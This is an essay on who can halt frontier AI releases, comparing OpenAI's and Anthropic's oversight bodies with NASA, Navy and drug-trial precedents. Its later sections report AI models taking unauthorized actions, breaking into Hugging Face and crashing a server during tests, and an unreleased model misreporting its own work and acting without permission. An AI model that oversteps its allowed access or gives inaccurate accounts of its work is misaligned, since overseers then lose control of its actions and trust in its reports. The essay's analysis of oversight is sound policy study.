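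The body should also decide whether something counts as an incident. If only the developer can declare an incident, it can keep the body out by not declaring one. NASA did not initially classify the Starliner flight as a mishap, although the cost was about a hundred times the threshold for the most serious class. According to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*, Isaacman attributed this to concern about the programme's reputation. NASA reports that its safety panel has since asked for timely declarations.

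### Overrides

SUBSAFE managers can't waive a safety requirement by themselves. Only designated technical experts can approve an exception, and they must identify the risk and answer for the decision. The shuttle programme, by contrast, controlled both its schedule and its waivers. It had granted waivers for 3,233 of the 4,222 items whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, and more than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

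A private company can always break its own rules. Schuett and colleagues point out that even if it broke a binding contract with an outside board, it would normally face only a claim for damages. The designer can still make overriding the body difficult and public. One option Schuett and colleagues describe is to let the company's directors override an ethics board's decision only by a majority as large as the board's. For example, if eight of ten board members voted to block a release, at least 80% of the directors would have to vote to allow it.

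NASA handled an override fairly well in 2006, because it was clear who had taken the risk and why. Its chief engineer and its head of safety opposed launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had redesigned a part of the tank that could shed foam. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them and explained his decision in public. The two men recorded their objections but didn't appeal, because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery returned safely, though one safe flight doesn't prove that Griffin was right.

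If a company doesn't consult its oversight body, the members may have no recourse except to resign. In 2022, Axon, which makes police equipment, announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board, and nine of the board's eleven members resigned. Axon paused the project within days of announcing it, but it also lost most of the board members who might have objected to its next project.

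A second channel to the public is more durable. In March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its Covid vaccine was 79% effective in an American trial. The trial's monitoring board could not force a correction, but it told both the company and US health officials, whom the company did not control, that the figure might rest on outdated data. The officials published the concern within a day, and by the end of the week the company had reported 76%.

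Companies will want to redact some of the published material. When NASA published its Starliner investigation, The Space Review found large redactions in the sections on technical causes, some at Boeing's direction. An override notice could avoid most of this problem by giving only the date, the vote, the name of the person who overruled the body and a short reason, none of which would help a rival or an attacker.

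### Deadlines

A body with no deadline can block a release by never deciding, and a company could fairly object to that. But a deadline tied to the launch date cuts the checking short. During the submarine Thresher's last shipyard visit, inspectors used a new technique to test 145 of its roughly 3,000 brazed pipe joints, under orders not to delay the vessel. About 14% were below standard. At that rate, more than 400 of the submarine's joints could have been substandard, and the Navy believes at least one of them failed.

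The review period should start when the body agrees that it has the evidence it needs. If a test reveals a problem, the body should be able to extend the deadline to check how widespread the problem is. If the body misses the deadline for a high-tier model, the model should stay unreleased. Otherwise, the company could get its model released by keeping the reviewers busy until the deadline passed.

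The body must also be able to meet quickly. Google's council planned four meetings a year, too few to respond to a model that suddenly starts behaving badly. Meta's board can meet remotely at two days' notice, or sooner in an emergency. Schuett and colleagues warn that a high quorum can bias a board towards inaction. Under a veto rule, a release could then go ahead because a few members were absent, so one member should be able to order a short pause until the others can meet.

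### What must be shown before work resumes

A stop is easier to keep in place when everyone knows what would end it. NASA will not fly another crew on Starliner until engineers understand and correct the technical causes, fully qualify the propulsion system and carry out the appropriate recommendations, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). Isaacman told Aerospace America and other reporters that earlier Starliner investigations had often stopped before finding the cause. The teams applied a fix or accepted the fault as unexplained, and the capsule flew again.

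The FAA grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months. Before it flew again, Boeing had to change the software to compare two sensors, and pilots had to train for the failure in a simulator. These conditions addressed the known cause of the crashes. By contrast, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board let NASA postpone the hardest reform, creating an independent technical authority. The board made 29 recommendations, 15 of which NASA had to meet before the shuttle flew again, according to Universe Today's *Columbia accident report released*. For the technical authority, the board required only a detailed plan before the next flight, followed by annual reports to Congress.

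AI developers often can't find the cause of a model's behaviour as precisely as an engineer can trace a faulty sensor. Requiring a full explanation before lifting a stop could make every stop permanent, while accepting any improvement in test scores would risk letting a model pass by luck again. The Navy took a useful middle course after it lost Thresher, limiting how deep its submarines could dive and lifting the limit for each one after an independent recertification. A developer could similarly bring a model back for a few vetted users, or without the tools it misused, while testers from outside the team that made the fix evaluate it.

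### Objections to a strong veto

When the body stops a release by mistake, users lose a helpful product, security teams may have to wait for a tool that finds flaws, and a less careful rival may gain customers. The cases above suggest that the body should judge only the danger and leave the commercial loss to the chief executive, who can overrule the body openly and take responsibility. If the body considers both, nobody will know whether it approved a release because the model was safe or because a competitor was about to launch.

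Outsiders may also know too little about the system. NASA had this problem even with its own projects. Nearly half of the people its inspector general surveyed said that some roles on its review boards were especially hard to fill. With Starliner, according to Isaacman, the agency supervised Boeing so lightly that it lacked the knowledge to certify the capsule confidently. This is a good argument for mixing outsiders with company experts and giving them full-time staff. The decision still shouldn't be left to the product team, which knows the system but has a launch date to meet.

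The third objection, that an unused veto proves nothing, is close to right at first but weakens as releases accumulate. Suppose one release in 20 deserves a refusal, and that a strong body would refuse 80% of those and a weak one 10%. A strong body would then have a 66% chance of going ten releases without a refusal, and a weak one 95%, so that record is not very informative. Over 40 releases, the chances fall to 20% and 82%, and an unused veto becomes a reason to worry.

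A developer can test the body without waiting for 40 releases by giving it a safety case with a planted flaw and seeing whether anyone stops the release. It can also publish how often the body has asked for more evidence or imposed conditions. When the Navy reviewed its SUBSAFE programme in the mid-1980s, it had never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine, but the reviewers still found complacency and people who had begun to treat the standards as goals rather than requirements.

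### When such a body can resist pressure

A stop body can be expected to hold out against a company that wants to launch if it meets these conditions:

- The people responsible for the launch date don't control its budget or its members' careers. At NASA before the Columbia accident, and among the Boeing employees who certified the 737 MAX, they did.
- A high-tier release needs its signature, and managers can't waive its requirements alone, as under SUBSAFE.
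- It gets the evidence directly and has people who can analyse it, like the monitoring committee of a drug trial.
- It has written down what would make it stop before the results arrive, as the torcetrapib committee had.
- Anyone who overrules it must do so by name and in public, as Griffin did before the Discovery launch.
- Work resumes only when someone has dealt with the cause, which NASA failed to insist on after Starliner's early test flights.
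- Somebody checks the body itself after years without an accident, as the Navy did with SUBSAFE in the 1980s.

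## Who can stop a release at each developer

OpenAI and Anthropic have both given people outside management some power over releases, though neither company's written rules meet all of these conditions. OpenAI has a committee that can block a model's release. Anthropic has a trust that can replace most of its directors but can block a release only in special circumstances.

Blocking a model affects one decision and leaves everyone in their jobs. Replacing the people who approve models affects every later decision as well, but it is slow and drastic, and users may already have the model by the time the new people start.

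### OpenAI's chief executive and the advisory group

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision on each release and accepts any remaining risk. The same person appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms. The group reads one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. It can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and suggest better ones.

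As written, the rule also lets the chief executive decide without advice from the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". This stops advisers from stalling a release, but a deadline for their advice would have done so without letting the chief executive skip it.

OpenAI records the group's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of its recommendation, so they might learn if the chief executive had overruled the group. Outsiders probably would not, because the company promises to publish its reasons for major releases but does not promise to mention disagreements.

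The group also depends on the staff who prepare its evidence. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

### How the Safety and Security Committee gained a veto

OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024. According to OpenAI (2024), its members were the directors Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, who was also chief executive, and five senior technical staff, including the heads of preparedness and safety systems. Several members would therefore have been judging their own work. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, so it could not stop a release itself.

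That changed within four months, when OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced in September that the committee would become an independent oversight committee under Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The other named members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general. Altman was no longer listed. Together with the full board, the committee would oversee launches and could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. In February, OpenAI (2025) described the power to delay as the committee's own.

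All of this was company policy, which the company could have changed. The committee's powers became harder to remove in October 2025, when OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object to its restructuring. Its first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Under the final plan, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation that runs the business. (A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with a stated public mission.)

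### The California and Delaware conditions

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, places the committee in the foundation instead of the company. The committee can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even when the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds, so it doesn't have to show that management broke a rule. This power is valuable when tests are misleading or the framework omits a danger.

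The memorandum is less clear about whether the committee works under an approval rule or a veto rule. One paragraph provides for a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, while another gives it only the authority to halt releases. The contract would presumably settle this, but OpenAI has not published it.

It is also unclear whether the committee could stop a training run or a dangerous internal test. The committee oversees safety practices in both development and deployment, but halting a release is the strongest measure listed in the memorandum. Any power to stop earlier work would depend on how broadly one reads "mitigation measures".

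On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' profits. This rule is unusually strong for a business, but a director who wants to release a model could still argue that a delay would deny people its benefits or help a less careful rival.

The foundation can also appoint and remove the company's directors as long as it holds a special class of shares. The foundation's board decides whether to give up those shares. The foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice before agreeing to any change that would materially weaken them. It must also notify the state before any material change to the committee's authority. The notice gives the state time to go to court, but neither attorney general gained a vote on whether OpenAI may release a particular model.

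Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, defended OpenAI's new structure as one that "requires primacy for safety and security" in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who had helped organise letters urging the states to block the restructuring, named two "silver linings" in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*: the mission-only rule and the committee's power to halt releases.

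### The overlap between OpenAI's boards

Kolter sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's, as both states required of the committee's chair. He may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and he receives the safety information its directors get. But if management does not tell the directors about a bad test result, the memorandum does not entitle Kolter to hear about it either.

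For most of the first year, all the other foundation directors also sat on the company's board. The states required a second foundation-only director by late October 2026, and Paul Christiano took that seat in September. Christiano is a former OpenAI employee who founded the Alignment Research Center, a safety non-profit, and advised the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he would be a director of both boards, which would not have met the states' condition, but according to the OpenAI Foundation he is only a non-voting observer at the company.

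Christiano also joined the committee. If the four members named in 2024 still serve, it now has five members, three of whom also sit on the company's board. OpenAI hasn't published the committee's voting rule, but if a majority decides, Kolter and Christiano would need at least one of the other three to vote with them to halt a release.

The overlap between the two boards weakens the foundation's power to replace directors even more. If the company ignored the committee, the foundation's board could remove the directors responsible, but most of its members would have to vote to remove themselves. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law specialist quoted in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), considers the settlement stronger than earlier proposals that would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants. But she says of directors who sit on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled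 by the potential for profits."

When the restructuring was approved, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business. An outside observer quoted in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) expected the committee to have a "pretty active role", but wanted to know how much the boards would overlap.

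Some evidence against Weissman's view came out in May 2026, when Kolter testified in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that had opposed the restructuring, Kolter said the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review. He also said nobody had pushed back. The testimony suggests that important releases do wait for the committee, whatever the contract says. But without knowing which models the committee delayed, for how long or why, an outsider cannot tell whether it stopped anything dangerous.

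The coalition found no public sign that the foundation has staff to help with this oversight, although the committee's members are part-time. The memorandum requires the company to provide the people and resources the foundation reasonably needs for its mission, and if the two disagree about how much that is, the foundation's board decides. So if the committee has no staff, the most likely explanation is that the foundation has not insisted on any.

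The attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face shows why staff would matter. The coalition reports that on 27 June 2026 OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The models crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its cyber tests three days later. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee. A part-time director could hardly have spotted the problem alone, and there was no pending release to prompt a review.

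OpenAI's published rules do not yet reflect its restructuring. The *Preparedness Framework* still places the committee on a single OpenAI board, which can reverse the chief executive's decisions. The newer *Frontier Governance Framework* refers to that text for details. It adds that the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversee the most serious risks for the purposes of European law, but it does not give them an explicit veto. OpenAI has proposed letting senior managers veto training runs. This would be a stronger internal check than the advisory group, but those managers would still work for the chief executive.

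### Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make what the company's policy calls the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or release as a result. The Responsible Scaling Officer is a member of staff in charge of carrying out the policy. The two then promptly send their decision, the Risk Report and the internal criticism of the report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so by default these overseers learn of a decision after management has made it.

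The officer also approves individual releases, interprets the policy, proposes changes to it, and receives reports that someone has broken it. There are some checks on this authority. Staff can report a problem to an executive who doesn't work under the officer, or to a board member if the complaint is about the officer. About once a year, an outside party reviews whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but it doesn't assess whether Anthropic's decisions were sound.

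The board and the Trust must both approve a Risk Report if a marginal risk argument "plays a major role" in the decision to go ahead. This is the argument that a release adds little danger because similar models from other companies already exist. In that case, the company must also describe how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

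Requiring extra approval makes sense here. The argument is sometimes correct, but every company in a race can make it at once by pointing to the others, and a chief executive is badly placed to judge it impartially.

The rule's weakness is that it depends on how Anthropic describes its own reasoning. It applies when the company has judged that the risk from such systems across the industry is high, and partly justifies going ahead by pointing to its rivals. Anthropic hardly needs this marginal risk argument when it rates a risk "low", as it did for sabotage in August, so a management team that underestimated the danger would keep the decision. The policy also doesn't name anyone other than management to decide when the argument has played a "major" role.

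Approval by the board and the Trust covers Anthropic's regular Risk Reports, not each new model, and the policy does not explicitly extend it to the separate analyses that Anthropic publishes for significantly more capable models. Anthropic could therefore release a model between reports before the board and the Trust have voted on the argument for it.

Under its marginal-risk rule, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done so and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's, but the chief executive decides whether OpenAI has met them, subject to the committee's general powers. A better rule would keep OpenAI's conditions but require the same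 approvers as Anthropic's rule does.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Trust is designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. It can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors, according to Stokel-Walker. Shareholders elect the other three. After Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, its founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, so they can fill those three seats even if every other shareholder objects.

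This protects the company from investors who might want faster releases. It also gives a lot of power to a small group that includes the chief executive, Dario Amodei, whose decisions the board is supposed to oversee.

The Trust's majority is also thin, at four directors out of seven. If the other three oppose halting a release, all four of the Trust's directors must vote for the halt. If each were 90% likely to do so, independently, all four would do so only about 66% of the time. The Trust could replace a director who voted against the halt, but probably not before the release.

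As directors of a public benefit corporation, Anthropic's directors are legally required to balance shareholders' interests, the interests of the people the company affects, and its mission, whereas OpenAI's directors have to leave shareholders' profits out of safety decisions. A director appointed by Anthropic's Trust could therefore agree that a release is risky and still have to consider what a delay would cost investors.

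Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the structure was "one of the most interesting corporate governance experiments we've seen." He also called it "a gamble of sorts on the character of" the trustees. The founders helped choose the first trustees, which might help preserve the company's mission but makes the trustees' independence less certain. Frazier had seen no explicit requirement that the board decide whether to release a dangerous model.

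The Trust can, however, act without waiting for shareholders, and changing its powers would require substantial agreement from several parties. A chief executive who knows that outsiders choose most of the board has a reason to listen to those outsiders. The Trust also has some influence over evidence through its powers over outside reviews. But the board only has to consult the Trust before changing the safety policy. If the four directors and the trustees disagreed about a change, the directors would get their way unless the Trust was willing to replace them.

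### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The other large developers published much less about who decides. Under Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, an internal governance body judges the required safety case, but the framework does not name the body's members. Meta's February 2025 framework leaves the decision to senior managers. Microsoft's framework, from the same month, gives it to executive officers or their delegates, who act on a recommendation from staff. xAI's August 2025 framework makes staff members responsible for particular risks but does not specify who makes the final decision on a release.

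None of these four documents describes a body independent of management that can refuse a release. The companies may have such a body without describing it, or may have changed their rules since 2025. Their boards could presumably intervene under ordinary company law, but at Meta and at Google's parent company, Alphabet, the founders hold most of the votes. An outsider would need the founders' support to replace those boards.

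Leaving the decision to executives can work well if they are careful. They know the product, can act within hours, and have nobody else to blame for a bad decision. But if they are under pressure to launch, neither staff nor the public can identify anyone whose refusal would stop the release.

### The arrangements compared

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI (2025 documents) |
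|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Google DeepMind: an internal governance body; Meta: senior managers; Microsoft: executive officers or delegates; xAI: not stated |
| Who can veto | The foundation's Safety and Security Committee | The board and the Trust, each with a veto, but only when marginal risk plays a major role | No body independent of management named |
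| Who appoints them | The foundation's board | The Trust appoints four directors and shareholders elect three | Not applicable |
| Scope | Safety in development and deployment, with an explicit power to halt releases | Risk Reports and the plans that depend on them | Mainly models that reach a risk threshold |
| Override | None for management; the foundation's board could presumably change the committee, after notifying California | None stated when the special approval applies | Not stated |
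| Publication of a refusal | Not required | Not required, though a redacted Risk Report appears every three to six months | Not stated |

Suppose most of the overseers conclude that a model is unsafe a few days before the chief executive plans to release it. At OpenAI, the committee could meet in time to order a halt. If the chief executive released the model anyway, OpenAI would be defying the foundation that controls it, and California could argue in court that OpenAI had broken the memorandum.

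At Anthropic, if marginal risk played no major role in the decision, the trustees would first have to persuade the directors to intervene. If that failed, the trustees could replace up to four directors. The new directors would then have to outvote the other three and overrule or dismiss the chief executive. This might be legally possible by Friday, but the trustees would hesitate to cause such upheaval over one disputed test result, especially after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023 and had to take him back within days.

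OpenAI has the stronger written power to stop a particular model, but its overlapping boards make it less certain that anyone would use that power. Anthropic's trustees have no stake in the company's profits, but they have no suitable way to stop a single bad release. Anthropic could fix much of this problem by letting the Trust pause any named model for 30 days without removing anyone.

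## How stop powers have fared under commercial pressure

Written powers to stop a release matter only if somebody uses them when stopping costs money. Most of the known stops happened in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training and OpenAI abandoned a model that was nearly ready for sale. As far as outsiders can tell, management made nearly all of these decisions itself.

### Sources of pressure

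Customers can switch to another company's model quickly, so a rival's launch puts immediate pressure on a developer. The cost of a delay is also easy to estimate. If a company earns $50 billion a year and a new model would raise that by 10%, a six-week delay would cost about $580 million, and more if some customers left for good. The chief executive can have that figure on the day of the decision, but nobody can say with much confidence what harm the delay would prevent.

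Investors add to the pressure. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares on the promise of a $30 trillion market just as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for slower progress. Karpf doubted that the industry should regulate itself, however sincere Amodei might be. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had conceded that commercial incentives could spur a "race to the bottom". Employees often hold shares too, so they lose money if a delay lowers the company's value. Business partners have their own launch dates, and some can go ahead without the developer's agreement.

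Some commercial pressure favours caution. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. Those companies then usually took more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the tactic but suspects that some candidates name a practice mainly because they want the job. The tactic also works best for practices that outsiders can see, such as publishing safety reports, and outsiders can't tell by looking at a launch whether somebody should have delayed it.

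### GPT-4, GPT-4o and the dismissal of Sam Altman

In 2022, OpenAI and its largest investor, Microsoft, had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve new uses of OpenAI's models. Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's approval. According to Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025), OpenAI's independent directors found out only when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a board meeting. When The New York Times reported the test in 2024, Microsoft at first denied that it had involved GPT-4, but later confirmed it. The joint board could not stop the test because Microsoft had both the model and the customers and could run it without the board's knowledge.

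On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. A planned sale of employees' shares, which valued the company at about $86 billion, was also in doubt. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

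The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. But Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. A board can't use a safety veto well without reliable information. The episode also showed that directors with full legal authority may not be able to uphold a decision for a week if the staff and the main investor oppose it.

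The launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 is the clearest early case of a launch date limiting the time for safety tests. According to The Washington Post, OpenAI's leaders set the date first, which left the safety team about a week to test the model. Staff received invitations to the launch party before the tests were complete. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the newspaper. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but accepted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

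The launch came one day before Google's annual developer conference. In its August safety document, OpenAI rated the model Medium for persuasion, which the company's rules allowed, so there is no strong evidence that the hurry let a dangerous model through. The same hurry would have been a serious problem with a model like GPT-6 Astra, whose tests included attacks that took up to 29 hours each.

### The pauses of summer 2026

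After its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, and checked each workload before letting it resume. It also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest run. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. It explained why it paused the work but did not name the person or committee that ordered the pause.

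The government apparently did not order OpenAI to delay Astra's release either, since a White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plans. Employees may have had some influence. In late July, more than 1,100 people at AI companies had signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support ways of slowing automated AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that some in the industry saw the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic as a direct result of the letter. The break-in seems a simpler explanation, though the letter may have made it easier for managers to admit that they were slowing down. Roon, a popular AI commentator quoted by Fortune, called the pauses a success but asked the companies to act before anything went wrong next time.

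Anthropic's pause was less visible to outsiders than OpenAI's. On 19 August, in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic maintained that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. On 1 September, the company disclosed that it had paused some of its own training after the three break-ins it had reported in July. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that it had suspended outside cyber tests of unreleased models and had stopped using its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments on those models for several weeks. Some of the environments were still off limits in September.

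The dates suggest that at least part of this pause was under way, or had only just ended, when Anthropic implied that it didn't need one. Perhaps the company saw its own measure as much narrower than OpenAI's, but a customer or investor reading the August statement would still have got a false impression.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision in September to drop GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint, because no incident involving that model had forced the company to act. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that OpenAI was days or weeks from launching the model in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, told Zeff that it was also less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to go ahead with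 tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

A rule that a new model must not be worse than the last one is easier to apply than a rule about acceptable risk, because testers can run the same tests on both models. It is also hard to dispute a week before launch. But it would allow a company already selling an unsafe model to keep replacing it with others that are no worse.

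CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* presents the delay as OpenAI's own choice. Researchers quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed it. Fazl Barez of Oxford University said that outsiders need a way to find out how companies make such decisions, and that they shouldn't depend only on a voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found the debate odd, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but noted that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely this model was to cause harm.

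OpenAI released a more advanced successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited about a month longer than planned for an upgrade. Barez had warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem does not necessarily fix it. The best evidence that the September stop achieved something would therefore come from tests of honesty and permission-seeking that OpenAI did not use while preparing the successor.

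### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had held back its next model. News reports differed on what it had stopped. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a pause in the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) described a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining, the first stage of training.

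A pause in general release keeps a finished model from the public, but the company can go on using it. A delay in pretraining means the model does not exist yet, so the delay also reduces risks inside the company, though customers won't notice it for months. Of the two, Amodei spelled out the delay in pretraining. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage in full. Fable 5.2 had gone on sale three weeks earlier, so Anthropic still had a new product to sell.

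Amodei attributed the decision to a higher standard for security and alignment, not to any incident. If so, Anthropic did what Roon had asked for in September. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company was also moving more than 100 employees, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build models to safety and security work, after moving dozens earlier. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. The trial is presumably shorter because rivals face no such wait.

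Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. This condition is weaker than the ones that ended the grounding of the 737 MAX, because the company decides what counts as progress after it has done the work. Anthropic could fix this by publishing, before pretraining begins, the security and alignment tests that the next model has to pass.

One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one group of models and might need its computers for later stages anyway. Another thought an employee would expose such a public claim if it were false. METR, whose staff now work inside Anthropic, could check more directly by comparing the company's earlier training schedule with how it used its computers in December.

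Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Some investors may have liked the delay, but Nolan reports that rumours had spread over the weekend about a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Those rumours alone could have raised the price.

### How much a pause proves

A pause is better evidence of a company's character when it is expensive. Suppose a careful company would take 90% of the cheap pauses that safety calls for and 60% of the expensive ones, while a careless company would take 70% and 5%. An observer who starts out thinking that the two kinds of company are equally likely should then update as follows (the figures are invented):

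| What the company does | Chance that it is careful |
|---|---|
| Takes a cheap pause | 56% |
| Takes an expensive pause | 92% |

The pauses of 2026 fall between these. OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, so it had a recent model on sale and expected a better one soon. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. The hardest test would be a pause that made a company lose its place in the race, and none of the announced pauses clearly did that.

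Outsiders also see the pauses that companies announce, but learn of launches that went ahead over internal objections only if somebody leaks the story, as with GPT-4o. Three announced pauses in a year would be impressive if managers had faced four serious objections, but much less so if they had faced 40. Companies could publish the number of serious objections without revealing anything useful to a rival.

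### Whether an independent body has ordered a stop

No public account of these pauses identifies an independent body that ordered one. The best evidence that such a body has ever delayed a frontier developer's release is still Zico Kolter's May 2026 testimony that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had formally requested a delay twice. Both requests came too early to explain the stops in August and September. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust may have encouraged the November delay, but Amodei described it as the company's own decision.

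In June, a US government export-control directive led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the clearest case of a stop that management did not choose. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the directive an escalation in the use of such controls. According to Quartz, Anthropic said that testers from the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and other organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking the models before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Official testing had not stopped the release, and the directive came within days of it.

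Independent bodies may have influence that this record doesn't show. A chief executive who expects a committee to refuse a launch may cancel it before the committee votes, and the public would then see only a decision by management. OpenAI could clear this up by stating whether the committee reviewed GPT-6.1 Astra and what it advised.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Developers have also made allowances for competition in their safety policies. In April 2025, OpenAI added a rule that lets it relax safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones.

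Anthropic went further in February 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* reports that Anthropic withdrew an earlier pledge to pause if its models outgrew its safeguards, arguing that the world would be less safe if one company stopped while others raced ahead. Its current policy requires a delay only in situations such as when it has a clear lead over competitors. Amodei says the leading companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the policy probably did not require the November delay and would not require another in similar circumstances.

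Both policies rely on a marginal risk argument, and its strength depends on how many would-be attackers would switch to a rival's model.

Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse AI. A rival's safeguards stop 50% of attempts, and a careful company's stop 99%. Half of the people use the rival's model, and the other half stay with the careful company because they already have accounts there or don't know that the rival's model is easier to misuse. The rival's model helps 250 people, and the careful company's helps five. If the careful company relaxes its safeguards until they stop only 60% of attempts, they are still more protective than the rival's, but its model now helps 200 people, and the total rises from 255 to 450. OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not rise meaningfully should rule this out, but to apply it, OpenAI would need to know how attackers choose between models, which is difficult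 to measure.

The baseline for this comparison can also rise with each release. If each new release adds 10% to the existing risk, every company can truthfully describe its own contribution as small, but after ten releases the risk is about 2.6 times what it was at the start. Using a fixed baseline, such as the risk at the beginning of 2025, would prevent earlier releases from making later ones look harmless.

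### The case for and against stopping alone

Amodei considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build the technology first and the world would lose its benefits. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. The company has argued that a real pause would need agreement from every frontier developer and support from governments around the world. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO* quotes the company as saying that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous".

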